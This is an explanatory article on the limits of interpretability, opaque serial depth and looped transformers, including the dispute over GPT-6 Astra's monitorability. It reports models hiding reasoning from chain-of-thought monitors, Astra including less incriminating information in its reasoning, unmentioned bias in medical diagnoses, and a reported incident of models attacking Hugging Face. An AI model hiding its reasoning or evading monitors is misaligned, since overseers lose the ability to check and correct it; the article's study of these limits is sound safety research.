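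Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. They also asked which neurons belong to every sufficient circuit, which neurons break the behaviour when removed, and how many neurons a network can lose without changing its answer. Many of these questions are NP-hard or Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which match the network on particular inputs, from global circuits, which match it on all possible inputs. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) draws a similar distinction for explanations of a model's decisions. Global questions can be harder because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on every possible input, and a network that takes 100 yes-or-no values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the gap between local and global questions helps explain why some circuits look faithful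 in experiments but fail on other inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues conclude that "hardness is not mitigated by keeping models shallow". They treated the number of layers, the size of the weights and other features as parameters that might be small, and many of the problems remained W[1]-hard. If FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can solve such a problem in time f(depth) times a fixed power of the network's size, for any computable function f.

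This is compatible with the comparison between 6 and 36 layers. Finding circuits is already hard in shallow networks, while at least one question about inputs gets harder with depth on a finer scale. Neither result shows that adding ten layers to a language model makes it much harder to explain.

Approximation doesn't always help either. For many of the hard problems, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. They also ruled out efficient methods that come within any percentage the user chooses, though this doesn't exclude a cruder guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest possible size. A third group of results covers methods that may sometimes be wrong or slow. Ruling out a randomized method that is usually right requires assuming that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomized solution,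 which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

Some more modest questions are easy. Adolfi and colleagues give efficient algorithms for finding quasi-minimal circuits, which are sufficient and contain at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. They may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. For a single input, a binary search can find one:

1. Put the neurons in any order. The full network works, and a network with all of them removed does not.
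2. Remove the first half and test what remains.
3. If it still works, remove more neurons. If it fails, put some back.
4. Keep halving the range until removing one more neuron makes the difference.

This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. Finding which neurons respond more to one set of texts than to another also takes little compute, since it needs only one forward pass per text. These methods give a researcher neurons to intervene on, but they don't give the shortest explanation.

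### When a single part is not enough

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved a limit on methods that examine individual parts of a model, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix, without considering the whole. They call these methods myopic, and the limit does not depend on computing time.

The models learned to continue sequences of several types of brackets, where "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. To determine which closing bracket may come next, a model has to identify the last bracket still open. An intuitive way to do this is for an attention head to attend directly to that bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do so.

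Wen and colleagues studied two-layer transformers whose first layer gives each bracket's type and nesting depth and nothing else. They proved that the second layer's attention has to meet only one condition, which they call balance. For any matching pair of brackets,

score of the opening bracket − score of the closing bracket

must be the same whichever closing bracket the head is attending from. If every score is equal, the difference is always zero, so a head that attends evenly to everything meets the condition.

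Attention spread evenly across the brackets can work because the contributions of matching brackets can cancel out. In "([]", suppose "[" contributes the vector v and "]" contributes −v. Only the contribution of "(" remains, and the MLP can use it to predict ")" as the closing bracket that fits. A researcher looking only at the attention pattern would not see this cancellation.

The theorem does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved conjecture, but it has technical conditions. Balance is necessary if every bracket affects the prediction after normalization. It is sufficient if the first-layer vectors are suitably chosen and the MLP is wide enough. The proof uses a six-layer MLP.

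The intuitive pattern, in which attention picks out the last open bracket, was also uncommon in practice. Attention patterns varied widely across the two-layer transformers that Wen and colleagues trained to at least 97% accuracy. Models with more balanced attention tended to generalize better, and training that encouraged balance improved performance on longer sequences.

Another of their theorems applies to single components more generally. Any transformer can be approximated by removing parts of a larger, random one. A component of the larger network can therefore look random even though the whole network performs a definite task.

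The argument extends to deeper transformers because, as Wen and colleagues note, relaxing their restrictions can only enlarge the set of solutions. For example, a 60-layer transformer could use two layers as before and have the other 58 add nothing. Misleading solutions therefore exist at every depth, but this doesn't show that training finds them more often in deep models. The theorems also don't rule out tracing a circuit through several components, and Wen and colleagues say their work does not contradict such research.

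### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture that had supported much of parameterized complexity, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause, such as "x or y or not z", contains up to three variables. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables.

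OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes about

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, multiplied by a fixed power of the formula's length. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input.

The new algorithms are still far from polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open and the NP-hardness results keep their full support. The position of FPT ≠ W[1] is more complicated. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* sets out a chain of implications that begins

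ETH ⟹ FPT ≠ W[1]

An efficient fixed-parameter method for Clique would therefore have disproved ETH. When most theorists believed ETH, this was a strong reason to think that no such method existed, but that reason is now gone. Still, the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, points out.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains what the refutation affects. The new algorithms also refute a version of ETH that is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class inside W[1], so FPT and M[1] are equal. W[1] may still contain problems outside M[1], including Clique, so FPT ≠ W[1] is still open and can be used as an assumption. Molter uses it to prove seven new lower bounds.

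The comparison between 6 and 36 layers rests on a different assumption, that two levels of the W(Maj) hierarchy differ. The implications from ETH separate FPT from W[1] and from larger classes, but they don't separate levels of W(Maj), so the refutation doesn't directly weaken this assumption.

| Result | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Barceló and colleagues: all four questions are hard for multilayer perceptrons | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
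| Barceló and colleagues: 36 layers are harder than 6 | Levels 10 and 11 of W(Maj) differ | Still open, no direct loss of support |
| Adolfi and colleagues: many circuit problems are hard | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Adolfi and colleagues: many stay hard when depth is small | FPT ≠ W[1] | Still open, but one major argument for it is gone |
| Wen and colleagues: single parts can mislead | No unproved conjecture | Unaffected |

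The new algorithms work when clause length has a fixed limit. Molter notes that a comparable algorithm for clauses of any length would imply FPT = W[1], provided that one can compute how large a formula must be for the algorithm to achieve a given saving. The fixed-depth results of Adolfi and colleagues would then no longer rule anything out. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that even a much smaller improvement for clauses of any length, from 2ⁿ to 2^((1−ε)n) for some fixed ε > 0, remains an open problem.

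The refutation doesn't make explanations quicker to find in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Trained networks and partial answers

Hardness proofs use networks that encode puzzles such as Vertex Cover, but trained networks may have structure that makes them much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case analysis is a limitation and suggest looking for features that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice. Adolfi and colleagues defend starting with the worst case because little is known about which structure researchers can rely on. They also point to experiments in which circuit-finding methods disagreed or produced unfaithful circuits. This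 evidence is weak because such failures have other possible causes, including backup heads that compensate when other heads are ablated.

NP-complete problems can also be manageable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues show that some circuit problems can be translated into better-understood NP-complete problems, which already have good heuristics. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

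Restricting the architecture can make it easy to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a model's answer, whatever the model's depth. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) concerns models that process each input with its own small network and add up the results. Suppose such a model outputs yes with a score 4 above its threshold, and changing its four inputs could lower the score by at most 5, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Fixing the first input leaves a possible drop of 6, enough to flip the answer, but fixing the first two leaves a drop of at most 3. The smallest set therefore has two inputs, and a program can find it by ranking the inputs by how far each could lower the score, as with a perceptron. This works for small networks with any number of layers because the inputs never interact. In a transformer they interact in almost every layer, so this method does not apply.

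Approximate answers can take much less computation than exact ones. Counting exactly how many inputs a multilayer perceptron classifies as positive is #P-complete, but running the network on 10,000 random inputs estimates the share to within about one percentage point. If only one input in a billion triggered a dangerous behaviour, though, the sample would almost certainly miss it. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always estimate the count to within a small percentage of its true value, because such a method would have to distinguish a very small count from zero.

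## How much reasoning fits between two written words

When a model reasons in a chain of thought, researchers can read its intermediate results as text instead of extracting them from the layers. Only the computation between one written token and the next stays hidden. The number of layers limits how many steps that computation can have, so depth affects how much of a model's reasoning people can follow without interpretability tools.

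### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Suppose an 80-layer model has read 1,000 tokens. It has run 80 layers at each of 1,000 positions, which makes 80,000 layer computations, but most of them ran in parallel. An attention head in layer 40 can use what layers 1 to 39 computed at the current position and all earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above. Because information never moves back down the layers, no chain of dependent steps can be more than 80 layers long, however long the text is.

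A chain of thought lets a model perform more sequential steps than it has layers. Over 1,000 tokens, an 80-layer model could run 80,000 layers in sequence, with a readable token after every 80. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models therefore have to write out their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks. It also warns that the ability to monitor this reasoning may depend on how developers currently train models.

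Complexity theory describes more exactly what a fixed number of layers can't do. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems using gates that take majority votes, however long the input is. Under standard conjectures, some simple step-by-step problems are outside this class.

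One example is a game with five cups in a row and a list of moves, each swapping two cups. The player has to work out where every cup ends up. Following 1,000 moves one by one takes 1,000 steps. But a model could first combine neighbouring moves in pairs, leaving 500 rearrangements, then combine those in pairs to leave 250, and so on, until only one remains after ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so no fixed number of layers is enough for every list, but a few more layers let the model handle much longer lists.

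Theorists call problems like this regular languages. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve them if depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for texts of up to 107 tokens and 80 layers for about 440,000, so every four extra layers double the possible length. When the problem is deciding whether a route exists between two towns on a map, every two extra layers double the number of towns the map can have. The limit is 128 towns with 32 layers and 2.1 billion with 80, which is far more than any model could process.

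Greater width is a poor substitute for depth, because at a fixed depth a model's width would have to grow faster than any power of the text's length. Writing a chain of thought works better, but the number of written steps still has to grow faster than the logarithm of the length. The proofs use an idealized form of attention and weights chosen by hand, so they show what a transformer could compute, which may differ from what it learns. However, when Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on hard regular languages, the depth the models needed also grew with the logarithm of the length.

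A single forward pass limits a model less on problems it can split into parallel parts than on problems where each step needs the result of the last. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can't solve this problem, so a model with limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

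### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to measure how long a computation a model can do without producing anything readable. Counting layers would be the simplest way, but it is unclear whether a normalization, for example, should count as a layer of its own. They count steps of arithmetic instead:

1. Write the model as a circuit of gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number.
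2. Mark the points in the circuit that people can read, such as the prompt and each written token.
3. Find the longest path from one readable point to the next.

The opaque serial depth is the length of this path in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without that limit, a huge table of answers to every possible input could replace a much deeper computation. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds.

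Adding up n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a small MLP that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
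| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The four neurons in each hidden layer work in parallel, so adding neurons lengthens the path only because each sum has more terms. With eight neurons per layer instead of four, each sum would take three steps and the whole path would take 11.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, at the longest text each model supports:

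| Model | Layers | Width | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 188 |

The largest model is almost five times as wide as the smallest but has only 9% more steps per layer. Nearly all of its extra depth comes from more layers. Text length matters even less, since doubling it adds 20 steps to the largest model.

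These steps are much smaller than steps of reasoning, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean the model can draw 4,490 conclusions in a row. A typical layer of the 1B model takes 169 steps: 71 for attention, 68 for four normalizations, 28 for the MLP and 2 for adding the results to the residual stream.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that estimates depth from a model's code in a few seconds. Its figures for Gemma 3 were about 28% higher than hand calculations. They suggested that mixtures of experts reduce depth, because the program gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has about as many active parameters. But the mixture-of-experts model also had only 28 layers, and they measured it on a much shorter text. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same program on Gemma 4 in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* and found the reverse.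 The 26-billion-parameter mixture of experts had a depth of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter dense model.

### Designs that allow longer hidden computations

A rough formula is enough to compare types of model. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width and T is the number of tokens. Each formula leaves out a constant factor.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
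|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors for R steps | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In a recurrent network, each layer passes a hidden state from one token to the next, so moving along the text lengthens the path of computation just as moving up a layer does. With 80 layers and 10,000 tokens, a path can have up to 10,080 moves instead of 80.

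The third design is also called continuous latent reasoning. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model ends a forward pass by feeding its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. This lets it pass on much more information. Choosing one of the 262,144 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary conveys at most 18 bits, whereas a vector in the smallest Gemma 3 model holds 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits.

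An 80-layer model that took 1,000 steps of this kind could go through 80,000 layers without writing a word. Researchers tracing its answer would lose the text that breaks an ordinary chain of thought into stretches of 80 layers. Small errors in their explanation of each layer could build up over a thousand times as many layers.

A lasting memory could remove the limit. If a model can read stored vectors, process them and write new ones, each new vector can build on the computation behind earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a memory of readable text would not have this effect.

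### A simpler formula and the growth of depth

In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, first published their own version of the measure. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here d is the width of the residual stream, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Each layer has three sums over that width, one over the width of the MLP, one over the size of a head and one over the text. The formula has four log₂ d terms because it assumes that the MLP is four times as wide as the stream. It also assumes that each head works with about 128 numbers.

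Take a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, like Llama 3 70B, and a text of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, the depth is

80 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 80 × 86 = 6,880

| Change to the model | Depth | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,880 | |
| Twice the text length | 6,960 | 80 |
| Twice the width | 7,200 | 320 |
| Twice the layers | 13,760 | 6,880 |

Doubling a model's width makes most of its matrices four times as large, so the model can do more at each step. But the extra width adds less than 5% to the model's depth, the number of steps it can take in sequence.

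The figures from Redwood and DeepMind are not directly comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues calculated a depth of 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. Sheffield's team used gates that can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can do several operations at once. They also let normalizations run in parallel with other work. Because such choices affect the result so much, Sheffield's team recommends that developers of secret architectures report depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly known model.

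By Redwood's count, depth has grown slowly. Across open-weight models, it rose roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters would be about twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues combined this pattern with two others. Compute for training frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and the most efficient number of active parameters grows with the square root of that compute. Depth should therefore grow with the eighth root:

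5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

An increase of 22% a year means a doubling every three to four years. This is a projection from past trends, and Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that developers might find it better to increase depth somewhat faster. So far, developers have mainly given models more serial computation by letting them write longer chains of thought.

No open-weight model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Two open models were much deeper than the rest relative to their number of layers, for different reasons.

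DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is high because of the small matrices that blend its parallel residual streams. Each of its 61 layers normalizes these matrices with two procedures of about 100 steps each, which adds about 12,200 steps in total. But each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this result a flaw in their definition.

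Kimi K3 is a less clear case. Some of its layers use a form of recurrence instead of ordinary attention. A circuit can compute this kind of recurrence largely in parallel, so depth doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the text, as it would in a fully recurrent network. The increase in depth is moderate, but the recurrent layers have learned weights and could do useful computation. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi K3 somewhat concerning, though probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

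### Which states count as readable

All these figures depend on counting written tokens as readable and the vectors inside the model as opaque. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let users of the measure decide which states count as readable, and suggest two tests. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning using only the state in question. The other is whether training mainly pushed that state towards human language, for example by rewarding the model for imitating human text.

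Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter rule based on how developers built the model. A state counts as readable if it consists of tokens whose meanings come from pretraining on material that people can understand. Developers must also not have added other kinds of output or trained the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. Researchers can therefore work out a model's depth before training it. But a chain of thought still counts as readable if reinforcement learning later turns it into gibberish.

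The two approaches sometimes disagree, for example about methods that feed a weighted mixture of likely tokens back into the model instead of a single chosen token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as readable, since they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never encountered such mixtures in pretraining. If a model reasons in 1,000 of these steps, the two estimates of how much reasoning fits between written words differ by a factor of about 1,000.

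English text can also fail Redwood's rule. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a model that passes its final vector through a natural language autoencoder after every forward pass, so that a block of English text connects each pass to the next. If training rewards accurate reconstruction of the vector from that text, the text could become a private code. This concern seems realistic because an existing autoencoder reconstructed activations well from implausible statements.

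Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much depends on the choice. It is a text diffusion model, which starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that averages the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probability. Engels and colleagues calculated its depth both ways and compared it with the ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size:

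| Model | States between revisions | Opaque serial depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | None | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the depth to about a third.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors. The model maintained its performance on maths, science and programming tests when they kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. They then examined these tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Most of those above 3% matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position. Many of the top eight made little sense, because once the model is almost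 certain of one token, the other seven are nearly arbitrary.

This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma's intermediate states are mostly readable. The model also performed about as well as Gemma 4 in tests of how much its reasoning reveals. Under Redwood's rule, it would still count as having high depth, because it passes on vectors as well as tokens. Engels and colleagues caution that their result depends on details of this model's design and training, and that a similar model could become much harder to read after extensive reinforcement learning.

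Readable states do not always show the reasoning that connects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model that first writes "The answer is 8" and then "The answer is 7". Both states are clear, but neither shows why the answer changed. An ordinary chain of thought often includes the reason for such a change, because models learned to write it from people who explain their reasoning.

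Even an ordinary chain of thought can leave out something important. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports tests of four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families on tasks they needed written reasoning to solve. In a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex strongly influenced the models' answers, but they almost never mentioned it. A bias like this may need only a few steps of computation, so it could fit between two tokens even if the whole diagnosis could not.

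### What models can do without writing anything down

Opaque serial depth limits how long a hidden computation can be, but it doesn't measure how well a model uses the steps it has. To find out what models achieve in practice, researchers ask them to answer without written reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that varied in how long they take people, and fitted a curve to the success rates. They used the curve to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

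For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the horizon was about three minutes, with an uncertainty range of 50 seconds to just over an hour. The range is wide partly because the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 84% of grade-school maths problems but only 3% of KenKen puzzles, in which the number in each square of a grid depends on the others. A person may take minutes to do arithmetic that a model can do partly in parallel, while a puzzle that requires trying and rejecting options may need more steps in sequence than the model has.

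It is hard to tell how much of a model's time horizon comes from its depth. Deeper models usually also have more parameters and training data, either of which could lengthen the horizon. Separating the effects would require comparing models that differ only in depth.

Models can also improve without becoming much deeper. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought if pretraining gives them a lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is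 strongly correlated with better reasoning without a chain of thought.

The correlation doesn't show whether these models build longer chains of dependent steps. They could do so without added layers if earlier models left much of their depth unused, as Llama's weak late layers suggest. In that case, hidden reasoning could grow much faster than the 22% a year projected for depth.

Recent tests show the horizon growing rapidly. Researchers gave the tasks from *Think Fast* to OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and estimated a horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour. They had to make assumptions about longer tasks because the model got nearly everything right on ten of the existing test sets. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports more generally that tests of models before their release show a weakening in several of the properties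 that make AI systems possible to monitor.

Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking both opaque serial depth and performance without written reasoning. Performance is closer to what matters for safety, but developers can measure it only after training, and the result depends on how fully the model uses its abilities when told to answer at once. Developers can calculate depth before training, and it doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much reasoning they do before writing the next word.

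## Repeating layers instead of adding them

Developers can also give a model more steps between written words by running the same layers several times. This design, called the looped transformer, dates from 2018, but it drew wide attention only in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra. Critics feared it would let models do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. But running 32 layers twice gives a model no more sequential steps than running 64 layers once, and researchers couldn't fully explain ordinary 64-layer models either.

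### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer feeds the vectors that leave a block of layers back into the start of the same block:

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = F(h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) for t = 1, 2, …, T

Here F is the whole block and T is the number of loops, so a block of L layers gives a depth of L × T. The model chooses a token only after the last loop. Within each loop, attention moves information between tokens as usual. Unlike in a recurrent network, the chain of computation between two written tokens doesn't get longer as the text does.

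Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, is a simple example. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that the text passes through 22 layers and then through the same 22 again, so step 23 uses the weights of layer 1. The second pass produces different results because it starts from different vectors. It also needs its own stored attention keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing these between passes, but the model got worse.

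This roughly halves the memory needed for the layers' weights compared with 44 separate layers, but saves almost no computation. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, describes looping as a way to use less computing power on each prompt, which isn't true at equal depth. But looping can make training more efficient. Raschka points to SMELT, a September 2026 study that ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the model narrower to compensate. It estimated that such models need 6.8–18% less training compute to reach the same prediction error.

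The first design of this kind, Universal Transformers (2018), repeats a single layer and can vary the number of repetitions from token to token. After each repetition, a small trained function gives every token a halting probability. A token stops when its probabilities add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a token with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would stop after three repetitions.

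In Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, two layers process the input, a block of four layers repeats, and two final layers produce the prediction. The block starts from random numbers. On every loop, it also receives the output of the first two layers, a technique called input injection. Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging 32, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. The developers ran it with up to 64.

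Ouro, from ByteDance, runs its whole stack of layers four times. It has a learned gate for choosing which loop supplies the answer, although the released code computes all four.

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Loops | Layers applied in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn, training average | 8, of which 4 repeat | 32 | 132 |
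| Huginn, longest setting above | 8, of which 4 repeat | 64 | 260 |

By this count, both Ouro and Huginn are deeper than Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers and more than a hundred times as many parameters. But larger looped models have used fewer loops. Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model from July 2026 with 20 billion parameters (2 billion active), uses only two loops.

Extra loops seem to improve a model's reasoning more than its memory. Raschka describes experiments from 2025 in which looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step maths problems. A loop therefore adds mostly computation, which is harder to explain than stored facts.

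### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to passages quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a person with knowledge of Astra's development said the technique would make models reveal less of their thinking. The Information added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. The publication traced the method to the paper that introduced Huginn.

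Kahn reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called it possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He acknowledged that Astra's recurrence appeared limited, but his main fear was that developers would add more loops until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. He had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face, and that investigation had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning.

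About four hours after the report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. If it were 100 layers, Astra's could be anywhere from 50 to 200. His statement rules out a model that runs through thousands of layers before each word, which many critics feared.

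The statement doesn't say whether Astra repeats its layers. Raschka considers it highly likely but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, who led the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, wrote that no leading lab had yet trained a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at the largest scale, and that the day one did would be among the darkest in AI.

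Astra's written reasoning did turn out to be less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models before the release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results:

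| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on competition maths without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed an instruction that restricted its chain of thought | 48% | 93% |

The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the first figure. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and more often unclear, though still generally understandable.

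OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline to Astra's greater ability and not to its architecture. In Pachocki (2026), *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, the chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. As quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, he says the decline happened because reasoning now mixes with communication and tool use, models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* doubts that these developments explain the whole decline. It estimates that general progress would have brought the time horizon to between five and nine minutes, and lists recurrent depth among the possible reasons for the rest.

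Astra's time horizon was almost nine times as long as Sol's. Among open-weight models, those with twice the time horizon have had about 1.3 times as many layers, though that comparison had several confounders. At this rate, doubling a model's depth would lengthen its horizon about sixfold, so depth could explain much of the change if Astra were twice as deep as Sol. But OpenAI hasn't said whether Astra is deeper at all, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

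### Thirty-two layers twice or sixty-four layers once

A 32-layer block that runs twice is equivalent to a 64-layer transformer in which layer 33 has the same weights as layer 1, layer 34 the same as layer 2, and so on. Information can take as many routes through it as through any other 64-layer model with the same number of heads, and the two models have the same opaque serial depth. In the earlier example with a width of 8,192, Redwood's formula gives 64 × 86 = 5,504 steps for both.

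Deep transformers were already hard to explain before the dispute. GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020. In studies of ordinary transformers, researchers found backup heads and compounding errors in replacement models, and attribution graphs gave insight into only a quarter of prompts. If Astra had reached the same depth with separate layers, researchers would have had just as many steps to explain between one written token and the next, and more weights.

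Raschka makes a similar argument about monitoring. Repeating layers adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, but the model can still write a chain of thought. A model that computes more per token may need to write less, but the same is true of larger models. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar performance, and doubts that this makes Sol much less interpretable. In his view, repeating layers would be a special concern only if it made models present misleading reasoning more often, and he sees no strong evidence of that.

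When a looped model and an ordinary one are equally deep, there is good reason not to treat looping as uniquely opaque, but this doesn't answer Greenblatt's concern about later increases in depth. A developer who wants to double an ordinary model's depth has to train a deeper one, which is slow and expensive. A looped model can be trained with few loops and then run with more, perhaps with little or no further training. Huginn shows that this is technically possible. A company under competitive pressure could therefore make a looped model's hidden computation much longer without an expensive new training run.

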